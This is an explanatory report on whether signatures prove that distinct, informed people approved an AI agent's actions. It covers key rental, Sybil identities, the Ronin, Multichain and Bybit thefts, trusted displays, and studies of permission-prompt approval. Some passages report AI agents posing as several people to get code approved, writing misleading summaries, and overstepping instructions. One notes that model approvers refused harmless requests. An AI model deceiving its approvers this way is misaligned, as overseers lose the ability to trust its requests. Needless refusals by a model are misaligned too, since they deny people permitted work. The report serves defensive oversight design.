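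The paper describes two uses, neither of them built, for shared accounts that need several signatures. An officer could let an assistant approve low-risk transactions, or dishonest officers could secretly register their willingness to steal, and the wallet would combine their signatures once enough had joined. The existing prototype signs only three Ethereum message formats, but the finance director could enrol a key from an adapted version and rent out a month of approvals without ever seeing the requests. A company that insisted on attested hardware tokens would reject such a key, but one that accepts any public key an officer submits would not.

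People can delegate the use of their passwords and accounts in the same way. Austgen and colleagues cite earlier work that used trusted hardware to delegate access to email and online payment accounts. A code sent to an approver's registered email address, as in AWS's service, could therefore reach someone who is renting the mailbox.

The analysis assumes that the secure hardware works. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such hardware, and a renter relying on a leaky device would lose the guarantee of exclusive control.

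### Proving that someone holds a key outright

The company can't detect an encumbered key by asking the finance director to sign a random message, because the wallet can sign it for her. *Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel et al., 2024) proposes a stronger test that requires proof that a person has unrestricted access to the private key itself.

In the version that Austgen and colleagues consider most practical, a program in a phone's trusted execution environment shows the private key to the phone's owner and then signs a statement that it has done so. One such proof covers the rest of the key's life, because once a person could have copied the key, nobody can assure a renter that the secure hardware alone controls it. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) concludes only that someone has shown the key to an eavesdropper or could have, which can be true even if the holder never looked at it.

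Austgen and colleagues report that phones can already produce these proofs. Checking one on Ethereum costs about 1.5 million gas (Ethereum's unit for charging for computation), roughly 70 times as much as a simple payment. A company's own gate could check the proof without the fee.

However, the proof concerns what the holder can do, while the auditor wants to know who signed on a particular afternoon. The proof rules out exclusive rental by ensuring that the holder can copy the key. A finance director who has seen her private key can therefore read it out to her assistant or paste it into an AI agent's configuration file. Neither the assistant nor the agent needs a guarantee that she won't use the key as well.

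It also conflicts with hardware protection, because a token that never reveals its key keeps it from the holder too. The company has to choose between a key that nobody can copy and one that its holder can prove they have. For approving AI actions, the uncopyable key looks like the better choice, because attackers already steal credentials by the thousand, while *Liquefaction* is a research prototype. A buyer who wants one approval also has little need for encumbrance. The gate will use the approval within minutes, so the buyer can pay the officer when the signature arrives. In that case the officer did use the key, but in return for a bribe.

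### Separating the agent's authority from a person's approval

An AI agent that uses its owner's credentials leaves records that look like the owner's. *Agent Authenticator* is meant to prevent this by giving the agent its own keys, held by a separate program. A human first signs a mandate, which lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, and the mandate's expiry date. Whenever the agent acts, the separate program signs a record containing the action, a hash of the mandate, and two flags that replace WebAuthn's. The flag "mb" means the agent is acting within its mandate, and "ha" means a human approved this specific action.

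In the example, a routine database query would have only "mb", so the auditor would know that nobody claims to have reviewed it. The policy change would need both. This is better than a log in which every entry has the finance director's name on it.

The design requires the record to carry the approver's own WebAuthn signature over a hash of the record, because the "ha" flag would prove little if the program could set it alone. The service must check this signature before it lets the agent proceed. The flag is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the right person used the passkey. The design recommends that approvers use passkeys that stay on one device. Its threat model excludes attackers with administrator rights on the developer's machine.

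The "mb" flag depends on the same passkey, because the approver signs the mandate with it. Someone who controlled the finance director's passkey could sign a new mandate that permits policy changes and leaves them off the list of actions needing approval. The agent could then replace the file with only "mb" set. A service can reject such a replacement by always requiring "ha" for policy changes, whatever the mandate allows.

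The separation is most useful when the approver's phone is a different device from the agent's computer, because malware on the computer can then request an approval but cannot tamper with the phone. *Agent Authenticator* predicts that the design would have stopped Shai-Hulud, a worm that used stolen credentials to publish itself in its victims' software packages, because each publication would have needed a human's approval. The paper bases this prediction on the incident reports, since nobody had built the full system when it appeared.

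Better evidence of whether the finance director used her key has to come from outside the key. The company could contact her separately, for example by having a colleague who knows her voice phone her, and hold the policy change for an hour before installing it. If she said she had never seen the request, the company could stop the change. If she confirmed it, the auditor would have evidence that a thief with only her token and PIN could not easily have produced. The auditor could learn very little from an unanswered call, because the director might just be in a meeting.

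## Whether the keys belong to different people

Even if nobody stole or borrowed a key, the three signatures on the policy change may have come from fewer than three people. Suppose the head of security's post was vacant last spring, and the finance director enrolled a spare hardware token under that title so approvals would not stall. The new head of security never replaced it, and it is still in the finance director's drawer. If she signs with both tokens and the chief technology officer signs too, the gate counts three keys even though only two people approved the change.

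The gate can't detect from the keys whether they belong to different people. Each device generates its private key at random, so two keys that belong to one person are no more alike than two that belong to strangers. The gate can only compare the names in the enrolment record, so its count of people depends entirely on whoever made that record.

### One actor with several names

Any system that counts accounts, votes or keys is vulnerable if one actor can obtain several, which computer scientists call the Sybil problem. SLSA, a specification for protecting software from tampering before it reaches users, lists "Single actor controls multiple accounts" among the threats to code review. In its example, an attacker proposes a change from a secondary account and approves it from a primary one. The second account can also be a bot with permission to review code, so under its guidance, organizations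 should track who can control each such bot. Similarly, an officer who also controls a program with its own enrolled key has two votes.

An attacker who wants extra votes has to get past enrolment once for each vote. In *SLSA dip at the source of the problem*, BoostSecurity describes an attacker who persuades a software project's owner to give several fake identities access. BoostSecurity considers this increasingly plausible because new employees often join remotely without meeting their colleagues. According to WorkOS, which sells login software, an AI agent in a UK AI Security Institute test also posed as several people to get its code approved.

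### The Ronin theft

Ronin is a blockchain that Sky Mavis runs for its game Axie Infinity. A bridge lets users move cryptocurrency between Ronin and the larger Ethereum network. In March 2022, a withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that confirm transactions. On 23 March, a thief made two withdrawals, taking 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token worth about a dollar. Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach* puts the loss at $625 million.

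Sky Mavis ran four of Ronin's nine validators. The company's postmortem, *Back to Building*, says the attacker compromised one employee and used that person's access to reach all four. The fifth signature came from a validator run by Axie DAO, a separate organization. In November 2021, Sky Mavis had asked Axie DAO for help with a surge of users, and Axie DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the access, so the attacker was able to use it from inside Sky Mavis's systems to get the fifth signature.

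The signature check itself worked. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) confirmed that the signatures on the withdrawals matched the five validators. Sky Mavis learned of the theft six days later, when a user reported that they could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

In theory, a thief had to compromise at least two organizations. The forgotten permission reduced that number to one without changing any key or the list of validators. A review of who held each key would have missed this, because the Axie DAO validator did belong to Axie DAO. To find the problem, Sky Mavis would have had to check who could get each key to sign.

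Sky Mavis raised the threshold from five to eight. It had chosen five because some validators fell behind the rest of the network. Under the new rule, a thief with four keys from one company would need four more signatures from other operators. Sky Mavis also planned to expand to 21 validators within three months and eventually to more than 100. Adding validators helps only if other organizations run them, since a single break-in could compromise a hundred validators that share one company's systems.

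### The collapse of Multichain

Multichain, another bridge, used signing servers called nodes, which ran multi-party computation, the family of techniques that includes threshold signing. According to Fantom Foundation, a customer, Multichain promised in its terms that the nodes were "incapable of one-person control".

Chinese police took Multichain's chief executive, known as Zhaojun, from his home on 21 May 2023. The rest of the team contacted the node operators and learned that the operators had lost access to the servers. The servers all ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, and nobody else on the team could log in, according to the team's statement in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023). The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China* reported that police had also taken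 his computers, phones and hardware wallets.

It is unclear who moved more than $127 million out of the bridge on 7 July. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China* reports the team's claim that this was an "abnormal" transfer by an unknown party. The team attributed a separate transfer of about $107 million a few days later to Zhaojun's sister, who it said was trying to preserve the remaining assets.

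Fantom sued, arguing that the loss was possible because the chief executive had ultimate control. In *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), the Singapore High Court awarded Fantom $58,620.55 in damages and $2,129,250 for cryptocurrency that Multichain had not returned. Multichain did not take part, so the judge relied mainly on Fantom's account and made no finding on the merits of its allegations. The best evidence of one-person control is therefore Multichain's own public statement.

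Outsiders would have found this arrangement harder to discover than Ronin's. Each Ronin withdrawal carried signatures from identifiable validators, so a cautious user could have asked who ran them. A threshold signature looks the same whether strangers in several countries hold the key shares or the shares all sit on servers in one person's cloud account.

### What the EP-QUORUM checks compare

Schrock's EP-QUORUM draft tries to turn "different people approved this" into rules that a program can apply. The September 2026 revision is still one author's draft, not a standard. Apart from its rules on order and timing, it requires a gate to make the following checks and to refuse the action if any of them fails:

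1. The approval policy is well formed, and every signature is valid. For hardware keys, the device must also report that it checked a fingerprint, a PIN or something similar. One bad signature invalidates the whole quorum.
2. Every approver signed a statement containing the digest of the action the gate is about to perform.
3. Every approver is on the policy's roster for this action, in the role under which they signed. A genuine signature from an enrolled officer who is not on the roster fails.
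4. No approver's identifier appears twice, and none belongs to the party that requested the action. The setting for this check is called "distinct_humans", and it is on unless the policy turns it off.
5. No public key appears twice, whatever the setting in check 4. This catches a single key enrolled under two names.
6. There are at least as many approvals as the policy requires.

Despite the name of its setting, check 4 compares identifiers. The two checks for duplicates give these results when one person tries to cast two votes:

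| What the person does | Different names? | Different keys? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs twice with one key under one name | No | No | Refused |
| Enrols one key under two names | Yes | No | Refused |
| Enrols two keys under one name | No | Yes | Refused, unless the policy turns off check 4 |
| Enrols two keys under two names on the roster | Yes | Yes | Accepted |

A finance director with a spare token could enroll both and hold two of the keys, but she may not even need the spare. A WebAuthn device creates a new key pair each time someone registers it, so a single token enrolled twice in the usual way would have two different keys. The attestation statement would not normally reveal the duplicate, because it identifies the token's model and not the individual token.

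Schrock acknowledges in the draft that a quorum does not defeat "one human who controls multiple enrolled identities" and leaves that problem to enrolment. Schrock also warns that rebuilding a secret from m of n shares proves only that somebody combined enough shares. It does not show that different people approved unless each shareholder separately completes the signing procedure. The same reasoning applies to FROST, even though FROST never rebuilds the key.

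Schrock made the draft's language more careful in September, changing "distinct accountable humans" in the July revision's abstract to "distinct approvers and keys". The companion draft on receipts still uses some of the older language, and reports a computer-checked proof of a property called NoHumanFillsTwoSlots. Schrock notes there that the formal models do not yet cover the directory of approvers, so the proof cannot rule out that two names in the directory belong to one human.

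The experiment with Alice's and Bob's keys in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* has a similar gap. The software rejected all 1,000 attempts to count Alice's key twice. But the paper's claim is about distinct principals, defined as humans with exclusive control of their own keys, and the experiment assumed that each key belonged to a different person. None of its seven scenarios enrolled one person as both Alice and Bob, and the software would have accepted that person's two signatures.

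In another test, the experimenters registered the wrong public key for Alice and submitted 1,000 of her genuine signatures, and the software rejected every one. The experimenters intended this to represent an attacker who substitutes a key in the registry, but such an attacker would sign with the private key that matches the substituted one. The verifier would then accept the signature as Alice's, because it matches the key registered for her.

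### Enrolling people in front of witnesses

The most direct way to show that five keys belong to five people is to enrol all five people in one room at the same time. Each officer creates a key on their own device, which then signs a random number that a witness has just chosen. The witnesses record each public key next to the officer's name and sign the list. Enrolling together prevents one person from enrolling twice under different names, which would be possible if the officers enrolled on different days.

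Schrock has a weaker requirement, that a second party sign each new entry in the directory of approvers when the same company runs both the directory and the approval service. The second party can be an administrator of the customer organization or a quorum of already enrolled approvers. This stops the company from quietly adding its own key under an officer's name. The receipt includes the second party's signature, so an auditor can see who vouched for the entry. However, the second party need not have met the new approver.

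Verifiers are supposed to treat approvals as mere claims by the operator if only the operator signed the directory, but the reference software did not yet do this in August.

*Identity-Bound Governance* requires existing principals to approve any change to the registry. Like Schrock's quorum of enrolled approvers, this helps with later additions only if somebody enrolled the first group correctly. If the finance director already has enough identities to meet the threshold, she can approve more herself.

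A witnessed meeting also goes out of date as officers lose phones or leave. The finance director's spare token could have entered the system between meetings. The company would need to witness replacement keys as carefully as the originals and remove the old keys promptly. For a threshold signature, the witnesses should also check that the shares are on separate devices and that no single cloud account controls them. Otherwise one person could control all the shares, as at Multichain, even if five people attended the meeting.

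### Publishing who the signers are

Some cryptocurrency networks let outsiders check who the signers are. L2BEAT assesses networks built on top of Ethereum and sets rules for their security councils, which can change a network's software in an emergency. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* requires a council to have at least eight participants and a 75% threshold, and to publish its members' identities or pseudonyms. L2BEAT counts several keys that belong to one entity as a single participant, then calculates the smallest number of entities whose keys could reach the threshold.

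By this method, Ronin's 5-of-9 rule needed only two entities, because Sky Mavis had four keys and any other operator could supply the fifth. Axie DAO's forgotten permission reduced the true number to one, and nobody could have worked that out from a published list of operators. Similarly, the company's 3-of-5 rule needs only two people if the finance director has two keys.

The rules for this rating also require that outsiders be able to block a decision. If m of n keys must sign, blocking takes n − m + 1 outsiders, which leaves the other keys one short of the threshold. Base, a network associated with the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, has a council of Coinbase and 11 independent members. At the minimum threshold of 75%, nine of the twelve must sign, so any four can block a change. Ronin would have met this condition on paper, because other operators ran five of its nine validators.

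Published names reveal little about who controls the members. On Arbitrum, another Ethereum-based network, nine of the Security Council's 12 members can change software that guards more than $14 billion. OpenZeppelin, a security company with a seat on the council, warns in *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations* that attackers could use fabricated personas to win election. Identity checks can expose an invented person, but OpenZeppelin points out that they can't show whether a real member is acting for somebody else.

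OpenZeppelin therefore recommends judging candidates by their record and allowing no more than three pseudonymous members. Under a 9-of-12 rule, one person who secretly held all three pseudonymous seats would still need six other members to approve a change and one other member to block it. L2BEAT accepts any number of pseudonymous members, so its count of entities is less reliable when a council has many of them.

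A second committee adds little if the same people sit on it. According to a 2024 proposal on Tally, a governance voting site, Arbitrum had one group that could make slow changes with seven signatures and another, with a higher threshold, that was supposed to stop bad ones. Both had the same 12 members, so if seven agreed to a bad change, only five remained to oppose it, too few for the second group to act. A company that requires approval from both a risk committee and a security committee should check for the same overlap.

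Publishing the signers' names tells attackers whom to target, so a company could instead give the list to an outside auditor. The auditor would also need to see the company's arrangements for backup access and delegated signing.

### Personhood credentials

Personhood credentials are a proposed way for people to prove that they are different people without giving their names. An issuer, such as a government office, would give each person at most one credential. When someone enrolled with an approval service, their device would calculate a pseudonym from the credential and the service's name. A second attempt by the same person would produce the same pseudonym, so the service could refuse the duplicate without learning who they were. A different service would see an unrelated pseudonym.

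Requiring a one-per-person credential to enrol each key would be most useful for councils with pseudonymous members. It depends on the issuer recognizing people who apply twice, perhaps with false papers. A service that accepts several issuers also has to deal with people who have a credential from each. Someone who buys three credentials can also enrol three keys. Asking for fresh proof of the credential with every approval would catch a person who had acquired only the keys, but not one who had also borrowed the credentials.

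For five officers who work together, a witnessed meeting is cheaper than personhood credentials and shows the company which five people have the keys. The credentials would show only that the keyholders are five different people.

### Different people with the same interests

If five different employees who report to one chief executive each hold a key, the company has good protection against a stolen phone or a single dishonest employee. Its customers have less protection against the company itself, because all five may benefit from a policy change that saves the company money at customers' expense, and the chief executive may press them to sign. If the company controlled the employees' keys, L2BEAT's method would count them as one entity.

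Members with different employers may still share interests. Two outside members, for example, might both own shares in the company or depend on it for business. Checking the keys will not reveal these ties, but an auditor can look for them in contracts and shareholdings.

The auditor should therefore report the number of people and the number of organizations separately. Because one of the three signatures on the policy change came from the finance director's spare token, they represent two people and one organization. Replacing the spare with a key held by the real head of security would raise the number of people to three, but the number of organizations would stay at one unless the company gave a key to somebody outside it.

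## Whether the signers saw what they signed

Even if three officers each signed the policy change with their own key, the auditor still has to find out what was on their screens when they signed.

### The text on the screen and the bytes under the signature

The officers' keys sign a hash, which none of the officers can read. They read a description of the change instead, and the same approval service supplies both. Suppose the service sent the description "Keep server logs for 90 days instead of 30" with the hash of a policy that opens the backups. The officers would probably approve. The gate would compute the same hash from the change it was about to make, count three valid signatures and open the backups.

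Hardware keys do not solve this by themselves. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) point out in *Approve What, Exactly?* that a passkey authenticator signs the challenge it receives but does not display it, so the officer sees whatever the web page shows. The authenticator would set the same "user verified" flag for either policy.

In 1998, Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen named the missing requirement "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS). Their company, Cryptomathic, sells signing software. Its *What is WYSIWYS?* defines the term to mean that one must be able to demonstrate that the text on the signer's screen was authentic, and that the signer must be unable to sign a document that someone has tampered with.

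Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the phrase "intrinsically wrong" because a signer never sees the bits of a document, only one of the ways software can present them. They propose instead that the signer's display and every later verifier's display must have the same meaning, whatever computer or program produces them. The displays can look different, just as a faxed order is still good if the copy is blurrier than the original, as long as the recipient can read all of it. The company would fail this test if the officers' phone app cut off the policy after forty lines and the auditor's desktop program showed the whole file. The auditor would be reading rules that the officers were never shown, even though the file and its digest were the same.

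Josang and Alfayyadh note in *Robust WYSIWYS* that a faulty display can wrongly make a signer liable or wrongly release one. The finance director might take the blame for rules she never saw, or escape blame for rules she did read by claiming that her screen showed something else.

### The Bybit theft

Bybit is a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. In early 2025 it kept a large store of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in an account that needed three signatures. Its executives approved transfers through a web page run by Safe, a software provider. On 21 February, the chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to approve a routine transfer to another Bybit account, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint from the New York Times.

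Thieves had already altered the web page. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reported that the thieves got in through a Safe developer's computer. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) found in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the altered page worked normally except when Bybit's signers were approving a transaction from this account.

CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* summarizes a livestream in which Zhou, two hours after the theft, described what he saw when he signed. All the signers saw a page with Safe's genuine web address and the correct destination and details. Zhou signed last. But the data that reached his Ledger signing device was for a different transaction, which replaced the program controlling the account with one the thieves had written. Once the thieves had three signatures, they emptied the account. Half an hour after Zhou approved the transfer, Bybit's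 chief financial officer phoned to tell him that all the ether was gone. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the loss at about $1.5 billion, which made it the largest cryptocurrency theft until then.

Three people signed with their own keys, and all three signatures were valid. Unlike the thieves at Ronin, these thieves did not need to control any key. Safe's investigators found no flaw in the programs that checked the signatures, and Bybit said outside experts had found no sign of a break-in to its own systems.

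The signing devices had their own screens, which the altered page could not rewrite, but Zhou said he did not check the transaction on his. It is uncertain how much checking would have helped. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed the genuine and false requests on similar equipment. Some devices show a transaction as a list of named fields, and on these the two requests differed slightly, most importantly in the field for the transaction's technical type. In January, Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of the same type as the false one, so the type alone might not have looked strange. The false request also contained encoded data that a person could not read. A careful expert might have caught the substitution on a device that shows the fields. On devices that can't show them, owners approve data they cannot read, which is called blind signing, and the signer would have needed a separate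 tool to interpret it.

Ledger's tools for AI agents rely on the same final check by a person. That check gives little protection against a hijacked agent if the person can't tell a bad request from a good one.

### One web page behind three signatures

Bybit's rule protected it against one dishonest or careless executive, but much less against a false web page, because all three executives used the same page. Digital Money Box's *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* reports that investigators found the altered code in saved browser files from all three signers' computers.

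Suppose a web page has a one in 100 chance of showing signers a false transaction on a given day. If three signers used three unrelated systems, each with that same risk, the chance that all three would see a false transaction would be one in a million. If they all use the same page, the chance is one in 100 however many people sign. If Bybit had required five signatures, two more executives would have looked at the same page.

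According to CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation*, people in the industry had long considered shared accounts of this kind among the safest ways to store cryptocurrency. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* concludes that companies should check each transaction through several independent channels.

The signers' channels are independent only if their displays differ in ways that matter to an attacker, such as who supplies the software and who can update it. Separate computers were not enough at Radiant Capital, which CertiK compares with Bybit. Radiant lost about $50 million in October 2024 after attackers infected several developers' machines, each of which displayed a legitimate transaction and sent a different one to the signing device. The company's five officers all get their descriptions from one approval service, so, like Bybit's signers, they lack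 independent channels.

### Codes tied to an amount and a payee

Banks dealt with a simpler version of this problem. According to Kodathala and colleagues, European rules require banks to link the confirmation code for a remote payment to the amount and the payee. The customer must see both while confirming, and changing either makes the code invalid. Some banks supply a card reader with its own display, so the customer can read the details away from the computer's screen. *Designed to Fail* (2012) describes one that connects to the computer by USB, which its maker called "Sign What You See".

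The rule stops a thief from using the code for one payment to approve another. But if the thief changes the payee before the bank creates the code, the code will be correctly linked to the thief's account, and the customer has to notice that the payee is wrong.

Haupert and Gabert (2019), in *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, tested whether online banking customers check the payments they confirm. They asked 100 customers to pay two invoices, using the confirmation method each used at home. During the second payment, the experimenters secretly replaced the payee's account number and displayed the false details on the page that asked for the code. Most participants did not check the payment at all. Many of those who checked compared it with the details on the computer screen instead of the invoice, so they were comparing the false number with itself. People with a technical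 background did somewhat better.

An officer reviewing an agent's request needs a statement of what the company wanted, like the invoice, from a source other than the agent. For the policy change, this could be the work order in which a manager asked for the storage migration. If the order doesn't mention creating accounts, the officer has a reason to question that part of the new policy.

A payment has few facts to check, while a policy file may have hundreds. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who overlooks differences at assumed rates. When the display showed only the payee and amount, 20% of the bad actions got through, compared with 6% when it showed everything. Because the rates were assumed, the comparison is better evidence that short displays let more bad actions through than of how many more.

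### Signing formats that people can read

Ethereum's format for readable signing requests, EIP-712, existed well before the Bybit theft, and Bybit's account used it. The application names each field of a message, and the wallet displays the names and values. Rivas and colleagues explain that the format does not help when a field contains a second instruction in encoded form, as Bybit's transaction did. The wallet displays the encoded instruction without decoding it.

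A list of fields can also be too long to read. *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, includes a picture of a signing device prompting its owner to verify the 54th field of a single transaction, with more fields remaining. Under a newer proposal, ERC-7730, developers publish a file for each application that wallets use to display the application's fields as labelled text. The signer then depends on whoever wrote the file and on the wallet having the right version.

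In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) measured how much readable text helps. They first surveyed 50 people, most of them experienced wallet users. 78% said they checked the amount when asked to sign something, and 71% said they checked the recipient's address, but few looked at fields such as the expiry date. Qin and Duan then recruited 128 wallet users for an experiment with six simulated requests. Half saw a copy of an ordinary wallet screen, and the rest saw the same screen with a green, yellow or red risk rating and a plain-language summary, such as one stating that the user was letting a named service spend up to 100 units of a currency.

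People with the summary and rating made the right decision 84.2% of the time, compared with 67.9% for the others. The results for the harmless and the dangerous requests were:

| Request | Approved on the ordinary screen | Approved with summary and rating |
|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace (harmless) | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible (harmless) | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Allow unlimited spending (dangerous) | 36.5% | 9.8% |
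| Phishing request (dangerous) | 32.7% | 17.7% |

On average, people using the ordinary screen approved the harmless requests about 1.7 times as often as the dangerous ones. With the summary and rating, the ratio was about 6.5. This likelihood ratio measures how much a verifier can learn from an approval. An approval on the ordinary screen was weak evidence that the request was safe, even though the people giving it had used wallets before.

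The experiment probably overstates the effect of a summary alone. Participants mentioned the coloured ratings more often than the text, and a red label almost gives away the answer. They also had no money at stake. The published tests and percentages fit 103 participants, not 128. None of the six requests came with a false summary, the kind a compromised page would supply. One participant warned that "If it ever got something wrong, that would be worse than no explanation".

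### Signing the description along with the action

*Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions* proposes a way to catch false summaries. Each application would include a fixed piece of code, called a decoder, that turns any request into a sentence and always produces the same sentence for the same request. Applied to the company's policy file, it would work like this:

1. The approval page runs the decoder on the proposed policy and adds the resulting sentence to the statement that the officers will sign.
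2. Each officer's signing device displays the sentence. The officer reads it, and the device signs the sentence and the action digest together.
3. The gate runs its own copy of the decoder on the policy it is about to install, then checks the signatures against the sentence it gets.

If a compromised page includes the true sentence, the officers will read that the agent is about to gain access to the backups. If it includes a false one, the signatures will fail because the gate's own decoder will produce a different sentence.

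The record also becomes more useful to the auditor, who can read the sentence that the officers' devices signed. A description of the policy is better evidence than adding "I have read and understood this" to the request, because the gate can check the description against the policy.

The proposal assumes that both the signing device and the gate are trustworthy. The device needs a screen, which an ordinary hardware token lacks. Without one, the officers would have to read the sentence on the compromised page, which could show them one sentence and have the token sign another. Developers would have to write a decoder for every application, and on Ethereum each transaction would need more computation and possibly a second signature. One critic in the forum discussion objected that a short sentence can leave out something important, and that a false page could direct people to a fake application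 whose own decoder displays reassuring sentences. A defender replied that the proposal only protects people from misusing an application they already have good reason to trust. The company can meet that condition because it chooses its own gate.

### Checking the digest on a second machine

Signers can also check what they are signing without waiting for new formats. In *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, Trail of Bits recommends that they run a small program on a separate, secure computer. The program calculates the digest from the transaction details, and the signer compares every character with the digest on the signing device. If the web page has sent the device something else, the two digests will differ.

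Signers have to compare all 64 characters of a SHA-256 digest. If they check only the first four and last four, an attacker needs to match only those eight characters, which have about 4.3 billion possible combinations, few enough for a computer to search for a harmful action that matches.

A match proves only that both machines have the same data. If the approval service gave the harmful policy to both, the digests would still match. The second machine must therefore also show the officer what the data means, using its own software. According to CertiK, Radiant Capital's signers simulated their transactions, and the simulations didn't reveal the attack. A simulation is useful only if it uses the data the device is about to sign.

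The company could rely less on these checks by limiting what the officers' signatures can authorize. Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler account that allowed only ordinary transfers, along with a service that tested each transaction against fixed rules. Such an account would have rejected the thieves' transaction whatever the three executives had seen. The company's gate could likewise refuse any policy that gives an agent access to the backups, even one with five signatures, and require a slower procedure for the rare cases when someone needs such a policy.

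### Who should describe an AI agent's action

At Bybit, outsiders had to break into Safe to control the description the signers saw. An AI agent may control the description from the start, because many approval systems show the person a summary that the agent wrote. Kodathala and colleagues observe that the person then approves a description rather than the action.

An agent can mislead the signers without being hostile. Suppose the company's agent misreads its new policy as giving it access to one storage folder. Its request and its summary will both contain that mistake, so the officers will find that the summary makes sense and approve the request. A hijacked agent, or one that has learned to get its requests approved, could deliberately write a misleading summary that seems just as sensible.

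A trusted display avoids this by generating its text from the action itself, using software the requester cannot alter. In the system that Kodathala and colleagues built, a separate computer receives the agent's request, converts it into a standard record and generates the text from that record. The person's phone signs the digest of the record, and the computer carries out only what the record contains. Their formal proof that the person approved the action assumes that the page displays this text faithfully. Without that assumption, the proof establishes only which digest the phone signed, not what the person saw.

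The company's agent maintains the company's computer systems, so the officers would have to make sure the agent cannot change the display software. A second language model that summarizes the request would not be a trusted display either, since text in the request could influence its summary.

The agent's own explanation can still be useful, for instance by telling the officers why it wants the change. Schrock's scheme has a field for it. Kodathala and colleagues put this text in a box marked as untrusted. In their simulations, one approver was programmed to believe the agent's words whenever they appeared. When the box accompanied the trusted display, false explanations succeeded against this approver 54% of the time, the same as with no trusted text. Removing the box cut this to 5%. The company could leave the explanation out, or reveal it only after an officer has read the description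 generated from the policy.

Kodathala and colleagues also found that 15 language models acting as approvers caught 98% of mismatches with a trusted display, compared with 30% with only the agent's description. But with the trusted display, the models refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test material contained placeholder text that looked suspicious. The study tested no people, so it does not show how often a busy finance director would catch the same mismatches.

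## Whether the signers understood and paid attention

Even if each officer's screen showed the new policy accurately, the finance director could have signed without reading it. She could also have read the rule about creating accounts and missed the danger in it. Or she might have seen the danger but not known enough about storage migrations to judge whether the agent needed the permission. Her signature would look the same in each case, so it can't prove that she read the request, understood its consequences or was competent to judge it.

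Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests coding agents. They argue that companies often rely on users as the safety mechanism without giving them the means to do the job. They recommend making people responsible for oversight only if they also get the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

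Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how carefully people read these requests. Through a research company, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

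Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that can replace the prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of them, including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed six that testers had refused.

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans for a whole piece of work. This suggests that people examine plans more closely, though it doesn't show that they are good at finding danger in them. A user may reject a safe plan because they would rather do the work another way.

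The testers had no projects of their own at risk, and their prompts were mostly routine. Fatigue may not fully explain the decline during sessions, since the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because the same article announced that auto mode would replace the prompts by default for many customers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, which sells a similar product, likewise report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that users approve commands they don't fully understand, through fatigue or lack of expertise. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving.

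Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives the same advice and reports that the check missed 17% of a small set of real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. This advice covers decisions like the company's policy change.

### What one approval tells a verifier

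If people approve 97% of sound requests and 86.4% of dangerous ones, the likelihood ratio of an approval is 0.97 divided by 0.864, or about 1.12. Suppose the auditor believes one request in 100 is dangerous, so the odds are 99 to 1 that a given request is sound. One approval raises those odds to about 111 to 1, which lowers the chance that the request is dangerous from 1% to about 0.9%.

The 1.12 is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different populations. The 97% comes from users working on their own projects and includes any bad commands they approved, while the 86.4% comes from paid testers. Anthropic's article does not give the testers' approval rate for harmless commands. Even if they approved every harmless command, their ratio would be only 1 divided by 0.864, or about 1.16, and after 50 prompts it would be at most about 1.05.

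Two smaller studies measured both rates in the same people. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about an agent's requests. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send an ordinarily named file it had built from the raw invoices. One group saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. Another saw the user's original instruction, the file's history and a sentence stating that the file contained data from raw invoices.

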